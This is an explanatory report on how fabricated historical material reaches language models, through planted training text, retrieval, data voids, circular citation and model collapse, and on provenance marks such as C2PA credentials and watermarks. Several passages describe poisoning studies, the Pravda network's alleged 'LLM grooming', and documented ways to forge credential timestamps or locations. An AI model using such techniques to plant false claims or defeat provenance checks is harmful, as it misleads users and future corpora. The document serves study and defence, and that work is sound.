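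A denial in the same sentence may only partly stop a model from learning a false claim. In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model on statements that an alias "is" or "is not" a certain person. The model had learned the "is" statements better when they asked who the alias was, but not when they asked about attributes such as the person's country. It may therefore have linked an alias to facts about someone the text said it was not.

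A label's position matters too, because training software often cuts long documents into pieces, and a piece may begin halfway through a page, without the caption at the top. A three-hour video script with one disclaimer in its opening minute would be particularly vulnerable.

These are inferences from experiments in which thousands of documents repeated one claim and few or none contradicted it. On the real web, genuine pages may contradict a labelled fake. A correction that states the true fact should help more than a bare label, because it gives the model a different answer to learn. But the long warnings also explained what was false, so a one-sentence correction above a long, detailed fake may not help much.

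### Weighing sources while reading

A model that looks up pages has the text and its source in its context when it answers. Answering this way is a different task from learning during training, and a model can be better at one than the other.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured

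preference = P(answer A, with sources) − P(answer A, without sources)

If a model gives a birth date a probability of 0.50 without sources and 0.62 when a government registry supports that date and a newspaper supports another, its preference for the registry is 12 percentage points. Because the subjects were invented, the models could not rely on facts they had already learned.

Overall, the models preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 preferred information with a named source to information without one. They also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. The preference for accounts with more followers could lead models to favour the Facebook pages that post invented Holocaust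 victims, since some history pages there have hundreds of thousands of followers.

Repetition could reverse these preferences. When two social media users each supplied the same table, every model favoured their version over the government's, with an average shift of about 34 points. The shift was still 30 points when the same user's table appeared twice. But when the researchers showed the table once and named both users above it, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government's version. The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources, whereas a historian would count two copies of one letter as a single source.

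Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues had more success with finetuning. They kept a fixed copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to minimise

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher on plain text, student on plain text) + 0.8 × D(teacher on plain text, student on repeated text)

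where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The larger term teaches the student to answer as if it had seen each table only once.

This and a prompt about credibility together reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The largest reduction came when a government source conflicted with a table that had no source, where the shift fell from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The researchers tested the method on only one small model, with multiple-choice questions and tidy tables. It would be harder to apply to retrieved web pages, because retellings seldom match word for word.

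A search for an obscure or invented event is likely to find only one page. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested this case in *The SMeL Test*, a benchmark of media literacy. They generated documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and anonymous rants. In one task, they gave the model a question, 15 irrelevant pages and a single untrustworthy document that answered the question. They instructed it to ignore doubtful sources and to answer "I don't know" if it lacked a reliable one.

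Every model repeated the untrustworthy answer more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly every time. They did much better when the doubtful document contradicted a reliable one, such as when an encyclopedia gave an agency's budget as $11 billion and a short story gave it as $9.5 billion. Models that reason in writing before answering did best. Larger models within a family were not consistently better than smaller ones. Results were worse on real news articles, perhaps because reliable and unreliable outlets write in a similar style.

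When Ahdritz and Kleiman asked the models directly which sources were better, all of them could answer correctly. Learn2Discern, a later benchmark summarised in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), also distinguishes between models misjudging a source and models failing to use a correct judgement. The SMeL Test included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, so its error rates may well be out of date.

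The underlying weakness has appeared in more recent work too. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with the guess of a "predictor" whose accuracy the prompt stated. If the predictor is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong options, its guess should multiply the odds of that option against any other by

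*r* / ((1 − *r*)/3) = 3*r* / (1 − *r*)

At 25% accuracy this equals 1, so the guess carries no information, and at 0% the guess should rule the option out. Both models still moved substantially towards the guess at 25%, and even at 0%.

How a claim is presented in a prompt affects whether a model cites the prompt as its source. Sutradhar and Roger measured how often models accepted false claims from a prompt without citing it. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 77% when the claims were single sentences and about 40% when they were in documents. Further training could stop models from attributing claims to the prompt. After reinforcement learning, models from three families accepted 74% to 100% of a set of false claims from public datasets without citing the prompt. One of these claims was that Harriet Tubman was born in Barnstable.

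### Adding web addresses during training

The text a model trains on usually omits each page's URL, so it identifies the source only if the prose names it. Developers could add the URL back.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed the address of each document's source site, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text during the first 90% of training. The loss covered only the text, so the model learned to use the address without learning to predict it. The last 10% of training used plain documents, because a model trained only on text with addresses did badly without them. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. A model trained without addresses needed 240 billion tokens to match that score.

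The miners' strike of 1891 shows what addresses might do for false claims. Suppose that all 200 documents giving the wrong year, 1894, come from one content farm and the 20 genuine ones come from an archive. A model that copies frequencies can now give 1894 a probability of 1 after the farm's address and 0 after the archive's. But someone asking about the strike doesn't type an address. The model's best prediction is then an average over the two sites, weighted by how many documents each supplied:

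(200/220) × 1 + (20/220) × 0 = 91%

This is the same probability as without addresses, and the last 10% of training would push the model towards it. Addresses therefore help the model keep the two versions apart, but they don't by themselves determine which one it gives.

A developer could add the web address of a trusted site to each question. When Gao and colleagues put the address of factmonster.com, a trivia site, before the questions in a common-sense test, their model scored 60.9%. With the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content, it scored 53.6%. To use this method for questions about history, someone would still have to decide which archive to name.

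A model might also learn by itself to rely more on useful sites, as it did with the tags in the alias experiments. Gao and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the faster learning. Another is that addresses merely help the model organise its data. Replacing each address with a random string worked just as well on average, so the benefit seems to come from knowing which documents belong together and doesn't depend on recognising a respected name.

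*Physics of Language Models* (2024) gives a related reason to mark sources. When a small model's training data contained seven times as much junk as useful text, its capacity for useful knowledge fell by a factor of 20. According to Gao and colleagues, adding a special token before the useful documents improved the model's memory for them. The experiments used artificial biographies, and the junk was useless text rather than false claims about the same people.

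Later work has mostly tested which information about documents speeds up training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses did, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, in experiments with artificial languages, that models trained with such information were worse at identifying the kind of text they were reading when the prompt was short, as most questions about history are.

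Some developers already use the technique. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an openly released model, describes adding each document's type, language, subject area and source before the text. *MAPLE* (2026) added addresses and countries to news articles to improve answers that depend on a reader's location. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) comes closest to teaching a model to attribute a claim to its source. It gave every training document an identifier and trained the model to name the document that supports its answer. A historian could then check that document, although the model could correctly cite a document that is itself fake.

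None of this work seems to have included the most relevant test, which would involve planting false claims under doubtful addresses and true ones under reliable addresses, then asking the model about them without giving any address. The nearest evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, where the score rose from 35.2% to 38.5% in the main experiment by Gao and colleagues. But an ordinary model with more training text reached 37.8%, and each figure comes from a single training run.

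Slocum and colleagues put the same meaningless tag before all their false documents, mainly to stop the model from bringing up the claims in unrelated conversations. The tag helped with that, but the model still treated the claims as true when asked about them without the tag.

The form of the address would matter as well. Gao and colleagues found that a site's name worked about as well as a page's full address, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that the full address worked better. For fabricated history, the site's name would often be too coarse to separate real sources from fake ones, since the Auschwitz museum and the page that put invented faces beside the names of Auschwitz victims both posted on facebook.com.

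## What present models say about the past, and how their answers feed later corpora

Errors that released models make about the past are much easier to count than to explain, because researchers have to work backwards from a wrong answer, usually without seeing the training data. In the experiments with planted text, researchers knew exactly what had gone into the model.

### How often models depart from the record

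*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, the researchers wrote one account based on mainstream scholarship and another based on a documented distortion by a government or ideological movement. For example, the factual account of the 1957 Kyshtym disaster describes a Soviet waste tank that exploded and spread radiation across the Urals. The revisionist account calls it a small industrial accident and dismisses the reports of radiation.

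Another model then wrote 11 kinds of request about each event, such as a plain question, a fact check, a museum label and a social media post, for a total of 5,500 neutral prompts. A second set of prompts contained explicit requests for the revisionist version.

Three models acted as judges, including the one that had written the prompts. Each judge read a response alongside both accounts and decided whether it was closer to the factual one, and the majority decision counted. These are the shares of responses that failed this test:

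| Model | Neutral prompts | Revisionism requested |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 31.6% | 96.9% |

Few failed responses were outright falsehoods. The judges also scored each failure from 1, for presenting the revisionist story as true, to 4, for admitting the core facts with minor faults. Mistral had the largest share of failures scored 1, at 4.2%, or about 1.3% of all its neutral responses. Most failures softened or left out the worst facts, or treated the two accounts as equally valid. Some that treated them as equally valid may have been following instructions, because one kind of request asked for debate arguments.

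The much higher rates in the last column measure compliance. A model that writes a speech denying a massacre on request may still give the correct account when asked directly. But if the user posts the speech without the request, a later corpus will contain only the denial.

All three judges ranked Grok best and Mistral worst, but they disagreed about how often the models failed. One failed 7.9% of Grok's neutral responses and another failed 18.1%. On a sample of 30 responses that five people also rated, the judges' majority matched the human majority 86.2% of the time. No professional historian helped choose the events or write the accounts, so the judges could agree perfectly with a mistaken account. The country figures are also fragile, since Iran's failure rate, the highest, is based on a single event.

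Ortu and colleagues suggest that models may do worse on events with little documentation in English, but they did not examine any training data. In one of their examples, a model was prompted to write a museum label about a significant industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957. It described a dam breach on the "Nyadverka River" that killed hundreds of people. The model might have learned this story from a false page or invented it while answering. The response would fail the test either way, so the failure does not show which happened.

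### Several faults in answers about one book

*The Presence of Absence* (Waddington, 2026) recounts different kinds of error ChatGPT made when Lorna Waddington, a historian at the University of Leeds, asked it about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book published in Germany in 1938. ChatGPT first named Julius Streicher as the author, but Streicher was the publisher and Ernst Hiemer wrote the book. After Waddington corrected it, ChatGPT pointed her to a mention of the book in Joseph Goebbels' diary, which she checked and found to be real. In a later session, it told her that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In a third session, it linked to a supposed scholarly resource that turned out to be a neo-Nazi edition.

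The system gave her one good lead and three faulty answers, and the faults probably had different causes. Genuine pages about the book often mention Streicher, so a model could learn to associate him with it and then get his role wrong without training on a false page. The denial about the diary could have come from random variation between answers or from different search results. The neo-Nazi edition was a real file that someone had put online, which suggests that the system chose a bad page during retrieval.

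A model's explanations of its own behavior are weak evidence of the causes, because it generates them in the same way as its other answers. ChatGPT refused to make Waddington a picture of a German soldier in 1940 but agreed to make one for 1941, the year Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Its explanation was that 1940 was more closely associated with Nazi ideology.

### Telling where an error came from

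If a wrong answer disappears when researchers switch off the search tool, retrieval probably caused it. If it persists, the model may have learned the claim from false text or may have invented it. Researchers can sometimes tell which by searching the training corpus.

*HALoGEN* (2025) examined language models' claims about meetings between historical figures that never took place. It took 100 such claims from each of three models (OLMo, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B) and searched pretraining corpora for documents that named both people. Such documents were rare, so the models seem to have made up most of the meetings rather than drawn them from training text.

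The same method gave a different result for computer code. Of the 73 nonexistent software packages that OLMo recommended, 28 had names that appeared in its corpus. Many such names referred to something real in their original context, such as a file in somebody's own project, so a model can learn a false claim from an accurate page.

All the models in *HALoGEN* predate most of the fakes now in circulation. Its results show that models can invent history without contaminated data, so a wrong answer alone is poor evidence of contamination. These results can't show whether newer models have learned from the recent fakes.

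If the corpus is secret, researchers can compare successive models. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, investigated "vegetative electron microscopy", a nonsense term that began when software digitising two papers from the 1950s joined a word in one column to a word in the next. The term later appeared in Iranian papers, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

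Snoswell and colleagues gave several models passages from the original papers and had them continue the text. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense term, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Based on what is known about each model's training data, they identified Common Crawl as the most likely source. GPT-3 was also far larger than GPT-2, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data. But a meaningless phrase is much easier to trace than a wrong date, because a model is very unlikely to produce that exact phrase by chance.

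### The fullest tracing so far

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus drawn from Common Crawl, for long overlaps with about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected. They found overlaps in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread elsewhere before a crawler collected it.

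To test commercial models, the researchers gave them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of this state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the corpus. This suggests that their training data included the state media too.

The team then continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, and ordinary Chinese web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about the Chinese government than the original model almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had weaker effects. Commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. For GPT-3.5, human raters judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable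 in 75.3% of comparisons.

Each of these findings has other possible explanations, as the paper acknowledges, but together they make a good case that state media in the training data influenced the models. The findings seem to hold for newer models. Messing, one of the paper's co-authors, ran a replication on systems released since the original tests and found that they completed the state media phrases at substantially higher rates.

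However, the paper is about favourable and unfavourable opinions, and the state articles mostly concerned real leaders and institutions. No published study appears to have traced a fabricated historical item into the weights of a released model. We can infer little from this about how often contamination happens, because almost nobody outside the large developers can search their training data.

Known hoaxes would be a good place to start. *Hoaxpedia* (2024) collected hoax articles from Wikipedia to train models to recognise them, but researchers could also search for those articles in open corpora. Zhemao's hoaxes on the Chinese Wikipedia would be especially useful for testing models, because they include invented uprisings and a detailed silver mine that a model is unlikely to describe in the same way by chance. Researchers would need to exclude or account for the many later pages that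 expose the hoax.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known claim that someone has deliberately contaminated AI systems concerns Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites. The network mainly republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, and it published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the AI Incident Database. Few people read it, and The Decoder reported that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

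NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, argues that AI is the intended audience of a Moscow-based network that publishes false claims. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that, in an audit using 15 false stories, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Mass-publishing claims so that language models will repeat them has become known as "LLM grooming".

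In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) propose data voids as another explanation. A data void is a subject on which reliable sources have published little, so a search mostly finds unreliable ones. The researchers ran each of 13 prompts four times on four chatbots from each of two countries, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited Pravda called the claims unverified or linked them to disinformation.

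How often the answers cited Pravda depended heavily on the prompt. Three prompts concerned widely debunked claims, and none of their 96 answers cited Pravda. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report and produced 14 citations in 160 answers. Another five closely followed obscure stories found only on Pravda sites, such as details about biological laboratories in Armenia, and produced 20 citations in 160 answers. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations for all kinds of prompts. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for counting some answers that identified the claims as disinformation.

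The second audit suggests that the 33% figure is too high for ordinary questions, but its argument against the grooming explanation is less convincing. A deliberate campaign could also produce citations mainly for obscure prompts, because chatbots are easiest to influence on subjects with little reliable coverage. Alyukov and colleagues concede that a campaign could target these data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does so, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not the mainstream media has covered the subject. Lawfare treats both explanations as partly true.

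Neither audit shows what the models learned in training. A citation to a Pravda page is evidence that a search tool found the page, and Sadeghi and Blachez say the network targets the chatbots' "retrieved data". Some press reports did not distinguish retrieval from training. Meduza headlined its article *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), although the article quotes NewsGuard's wording.

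Whichever side is right, the practical lesson for fabricated history is that newly invented events are data voids, just as obscure ones are. For example, no historian had written about Solomon Fairfax when his story first appeared on YouTube.

### How repeated answers become further witnesses

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, created a data void on purpose. In early 2024 her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and wrote about it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no journal has reviewed). Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes the jokes in the preprints, which included thanks to colleagues at the Starship Enterprise. At least one preprint contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

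By April 2024, Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini and ChatGPT also treated it as real. This took only weeks, so the chatbots more likely retrieved the claim than learned it in training. Library Learning Space reported that other researchers then cited the fake preprints in peer-reviewed papers. A chatbot that looks up bixonimania may now find those papers too, which look like independent evidence that the condition exists.

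This is circular citation, in which several sources seem to confirm a claim but all got it from the same place. The problem is much older than AI, and historians deal with it by checking where each source got its information. Language models make it easier to miss, because a user can paste a model's answer into a web page without naming the model, and the model often can't identify where its answer came from. If the wording is new, the next crawl can add the page to a corpus as a separate document.

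Suppose that a corpus contains 20 genuine documents that correctly date the miners' strike to 1891 and 30 fakes that date it to 1894. A model that copies these frequencies gives 1894 a probability of 60%. If the model always gives its most likely answer, and 100 people publish that answer, the next corpus contains 130 documents for 1894 and 20 for 1891. The false share rises to 87%. Another 100 documents with the false date would raise it to 92%.

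With only five fakes, the false share would start at 5/25, or 20%, and the same process would reduce it. The model would always answer 1891, so 100 new pages would bring the false share down to 4%. If the model instead sampled its answers at their learned frequencies, about 20 of the 100 new pages would give 1894, and the false share would stay at roughly 20%. The loop therefore tends to make the more common version even more common, at least when models give their most likely answer.

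This assumes that people publish true and false answers equally often, but they may be more likely to publish a surprising story about the past than a correct date. For a wholly invented person such as Fairfax, each retelling also gives a later model another chance to learn the story.

Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company launched in late 2025, is an example of one model's text reaching users through another. The Guardian reported that its entry on the historian Richard Evans invented parts of his career, including which professor he had succeeded at Cambridge. EDMO's *Elon Musk’s latest move* reports that it had more than six million articles by mid-January 2026, many of them taken almost entirely from Wikipedia. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, still found it unreliable a year after its launch, though good at finding obscure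 details.

ChatGPT has used Grokipedia as a source. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk's Grokipedia in Factual Answers* reports a test by The Guardian in which ChatGPT cited Grokipedia nine times in response to just over a dozen queries. ChatGPT cited it when answering questions about obscure subjects, but not about widely discussed ones such as the attack on the US Capitol. One answer repeated discredited claims about the historian Richard Evans.

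These cases document parts of the loop through retrieval. Nobody has yet traced a false historical event from a model's answer, through a web crawl, into a later model's weights.

### Training on model output

More research covers what happens when developers train new models on the output of older ones. It mostly concerns model collapse, which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines as a decline in performance as successive generations of models use more and more synthetic data. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarises an influential 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues, who found that small errors accumulate first and rare events later vanish permanently.

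A simple example shows why. Suppose that 19th-century strikes lasted 30 days on average, with a standard deviation of 10 days (a variance of 100). A model learns only the average and the variance, then generates ten strike lengths from a bell curve with those values. The next model estimates a new average and variance from only these ten numbers, then generates ten more.

The numbers in a small sample lie closer to their own average than to the true one, so the estimated variance tends to be too small. If each model uses the basic formula, which divides by the number of values, the expected variance after *t* generations is

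100 × (1 − 1/10)^*t*

After ten generations the variance is about 35, a standard deviation of 5.9 days. In the original data, about one strike in 740 lasted more than 60 days. With the same average and this narrower spread, only about one in five million would last that long, even though nobody removed the long strikes from the data.

The average also shifts, because each sample of ten differs slightly from the distribution that produced it. After ten generations it would typically be about eight days away from the true 30 days. The last model would generate strike lengths that are close to one another but centred on the wrong value. Larger samples slow these changes. With 1,000 strike lengths per generation, the expected variance after ten generations would still be 99.

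Theoretical work has found similar effects in more general settings. *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) studied regression, in which a model learns to predict a number from other numbers. When each model trains only on the previous model's output, the error grows by a fixed amount with each generation.

### What changes when the real data stay

Developers don't normally throw away all their old data, and Common Crawl keeps its old collections. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) therefore studied what happens when each model generation's output is added to the existing data and nothing is removed. In its linear models, the error stays below a fixed limit no matter how many generations follow.

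In the strike example, if the standard deviation stays at 10 days and the model has to learn only the average, each sample of ten adds an independent random error to the average, with a variance of 100/10, or 10. If every sample replaces the last, the variances add up. After ten samples the variance of the error is 100, so the typical error is 10 days.

If the samples accumulate, the second one makes up only half of the data, so its error counts for half and its variance for a quarter. The third counts for a third, and so on. The variance of the total error is

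10 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)

which never exceeds 16.5. The typical error after ten samples is 3.9 days, and it can never rise above about 4.1. This holds even though the one sample of real strikes makes up an ever smaller share of the data.

A less reassuring paper, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), examined synthetic data that follow a slightly wrong rule and found that even a small proportion can prevent a model from improving as much as it should with more data. This result doesn't directly contradict *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, because that paper counts only errors that grow without limit as collapse, while *Strong Model Collapse* also counts errors that stop falling as expected. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a 2025 review that identified eight definitions of model collapse in use.

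Recent papers examine how much real data is needed to prevent model collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable in a simple setting where synthetic data replace all the real data, but argues that keeping even 1% of real data changes the outcome qualitatively. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), however, cites evidence that small, fixed proportions of real data are insufficient, and treats the amount needed as an open mathematical question.

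The web resembles the accumulating case more than the replacing one, since about three-quarters of pages still contain no detectable AI text and older crawls remain available. A complete collapse of future models therefore looks unlikely. But the theory assumes that "real" data is correct, and the data developers would keep includes fakes published in 2025.

### Losing rare facts and spreading false ones

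*Context Collapse* defines the disappearance of rare but genuine data separately from the appearance of data with no basis in the original. The spread of a fabricated event is closer to the second problem, except that people may have put the fabrication in the original data.

Rare facts can disappear by chance. Suppose one page in 1,000 about 19th-century strikes mentions a small strike in a particular village. A model that copied these frequencies perfectly and wrote 1,000 new pages would have a 37% chance of never mentioning it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Later models could then still learn about the strike if the old pages were kept, but not if the new pages replaced them.

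Keeping the earlier data does not remove a fake that was already in it. In the example with accumulating samples, the error in the first sample stays in the average at full strength, because every later sample builds on it. The bound limits only the further error that later samples add. A corpus could keep every genuine page about the strike of 1891 and still favour the wrong year.

Model collapse and fabricated history also need different tests. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that models trained on their own output can stay fluent while becoming less factually accurate, and that earlier studies of collapse offer no way to tell whether an unlabelled corpus is affected. It proposes a detector that focuses particularly on rare content, which collapse removes. But Zhemao's articles added a lot of rare content, including the soil composition at a silver mine, so a test for missing detail would be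 unlikely to flag them and might even rate the corpus more highly for containing them.

Some present answers could contribute to the loss of genuine facts. The softened accounts that Ortu and colleagues found would add pages that mention an atrocity but omit the facts that made it an atrocity. Waddington asked four models about effective forest management in June 2025, and all four left out Indigenous practices, despite extensive scholarship on the subject. A newer model did the same in March 2026. The original training data may already have favoured Western forestry, so these omissions are not evidence of model collapse. But if people publish many such answers, the omitted facts will make up a smaller share of later models' training data.

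Losing genuine records would also make fabrication easier. If 15 of the 20 genuine documents about the strike of 1891 dropped out of later corpora, a forger would need only six consistent fakes, instead of 21, to outnumber the genuine documents that remained.

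## Marking origin with signed metadata and watermarks

A developer who knew that AI had generated a supposed 1931 newsreel could leave it out of the training data without investigating the event it shows. Many AI companies now mark their output in ways software can check. They attach signed metadata, a record stored in the file alongside the picture or sound, and add watermarks, faint patterns in the picture, sound or text itself.

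### How a Content Credential works

The main standard for signed metadata comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its members include Google, Meta, OpenAI, Sony, Nikon and the Associated Press, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). In October 2023, Leica released the first consumer camera that signs its pictures, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

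C2PA calls each signed record a Content Credential. Take the invented newsreel from earlier, in which Mayor Edith Collier opens a tramway in the town of Harwick in 1931. If the video generator followed the standard, its software would build the credential in four steps:

1. It writes statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions. One might state that a generative AI system created the video, and another might give the date.
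2. It computes a hash of the video, the same kind of short code that developers use to find exact duplicates. The hash ties the statements to this exact file.
3. It combines the statements with the hash and signs the result using a private key, a secret number that the company holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can practically produce it without the private one.
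4. It attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms that the public key belongs to the company. Another authority may vouch for that one, and so on, in a chain that should end at an organisation on C2PA's trust list.

Software that checks the file recomputes the hash, tests the signature and follows the chain of certificates. If someone edits the newsreel in a compatible program, the program adds a new credential and records the earlier file as an "ingredient". A file's credentials can therefore link it to several earlier files.

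### What a valid signature proves

A valid credential shows that someone with a particular key signed its statements, and that nobody has since changed the statements or the protected parts of the file. It doesn't show that the statements are true or that the scene happened. Someone could play the Harwick newsreel on a good screen and film it with a signing camera. The new recording would carry a valid credential whether or not the tramway opening it shows ever took place.

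Even the narrower guarantee has gaps. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed the C2PA specifications and several products that follow them. They found that an attacker can replace a credential's timestamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. The hash also doesn't cover some parts of a file. The researchers changed the location recorded in a picture from a Google Pixel 10 Pro phone, and a checking tool displayed the false location without a warning.

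A photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, which should have made the signature worthless. Months later, one checking tool still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional, partly to protect privacy.

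Google and C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, but version 2.4 of the specifications, released in April 2026, addressed none of the others. These weaknesses mostly help someone who wants a fake to look genuine. A credential that identifies a file as AI-generated is more trustworthy, because few people have a reason to forge such a label.

### Watermarks in pictures and sound

By May 2026, Google had added its SynthID watermark to more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, by its own count (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*). OpenAI started adding SynthID to its images that month and to its audio in July (OpenAI, 2026, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*).

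*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for pictures, which uses two neural networks trained together. The encoder makes small changes to a finished picture, and the decoder scores how likely a picture is to contain the mark. Training penalises missed marks and false alarms, and limits how visibly the encoder may alter the picture. The training software also crops, compresses or otherwise edits the marked picture before passing it to the decoder, so that the networks learn a pattern that survives such edits.

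The developers then need a threshold for the score. They run the decoder on *n* unmarked pictures, and for a new picture they compute

*p* = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

If 4 out of 9,999 unmarked pictures score as high as the new one, *p* is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. A detector that flags every picture with a *p* of 0.001 or less would flag this one. It would also wrongly flag about one in 1,000 unmarked pictures, if those pictures resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

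Gowal and colleagues tested a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, using 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit. With the false alarm rate set at 0.1%, the detector found 99.98% of the watermarks after edits of random strength and 98.06% after the most severe combinations of edits. These were everyday edits, and someone determined to remove a watermark could try other methods, such as having a second AI model redraw the picture. The detector also can't identify images from generators that don't add a watermark.

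Black-and-white pictures are known to be harder to watermark because small changes to them are easier to see. Developers may therefore make the watermark fainter or leave some pictures unmarked. This affects fabricated history because fake photographs of events before the age of colour film will usually be black and white. The 10,000 test photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection of mostly modern colour pictures, so the results may not hold for a fake snapshot from Gallipoli.

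### Watermarks in text

Language models learn mostly from text, which can be watermarked by influencing the choice of words rather than altering pixels. In one of the simplest schemes, software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the model's list of tokens into "green" ones and others, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose green ones. A detector with the key counts the green tokens.

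Suppose that half of all tokens are green. Someone who doesn't know the key would use about 100 green tokens in a 200-token text. The chance of using 130 or more is about one in 75,000, so a text with 130 is very probably marked. In a 20-token text, the same proportion or higher, 13 or more green tokens, would occur by chance 13% of the time, so short texts can't be tested reliably. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, the drafters of the EU's code of practice on marking set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Many picture captions are shorter than that.

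Longer texts can cause false alarms too. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven text watermarks, including the text version of SynthID, which Google uses and Anthropic has adapted, and a reconstruction of OpenAI's textGrain. They set each detector to flag 1% of unmarked text and found two ways this calibration could fail.

A stated error rate may be an average over many possible keys, but a company uses one key for everything. If 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average is 1%, but a company using one of the worse keys has a 10% error rate. Some keys for the reconstructed textGrain had error rates well above 1%.

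SynthID's detector takes its threshold from sample texts and is reliable only for text like those samples. On Python code, its error rate was too high with every key. In the worst case the researchers illustrate, the detector falsely flagged more than 40% of unmarked items.

Old writing may also differ from the samples. A transcribed parish register or ledger repeats the same phrases for pages and looks little like a modern web article. Dao and colleagues did not report tests on such records, so it is unclear whether a detector would flag them. Anyone filtering a historical collection by watermark should first test the detector on text known to be old.

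### Where each mark disappears

The Harwick newsreel might start out with a Content Credential, an invisible watermark and a logo in one corner. These are the usual effects of each later step on the two hidden marks:

| Step | Content Credential | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to a social media platform | Usually lost | Usually survives |
| Screenshot or screen recording | Lost | Usually survives |
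| Resizing or re-encoding | Lost, or no longer matches the file | Usually survives |
| Crawl that saves only the page's text | Lost | Lost |
| Captioning or transcription | Lost | Lost |

A screenshot is a new file, so it contains the pixels but not the old file's metadata. Re-encoding changes the data that the hash covers. C2PA lets software find a lost credential in online storage by using either a watermark that points to the stored copy or a fingerprint, a short numerical description of how a picture looks. Fingerprints survive editing, but Gowal and colleagues warn that false matches become more common as the database grows.

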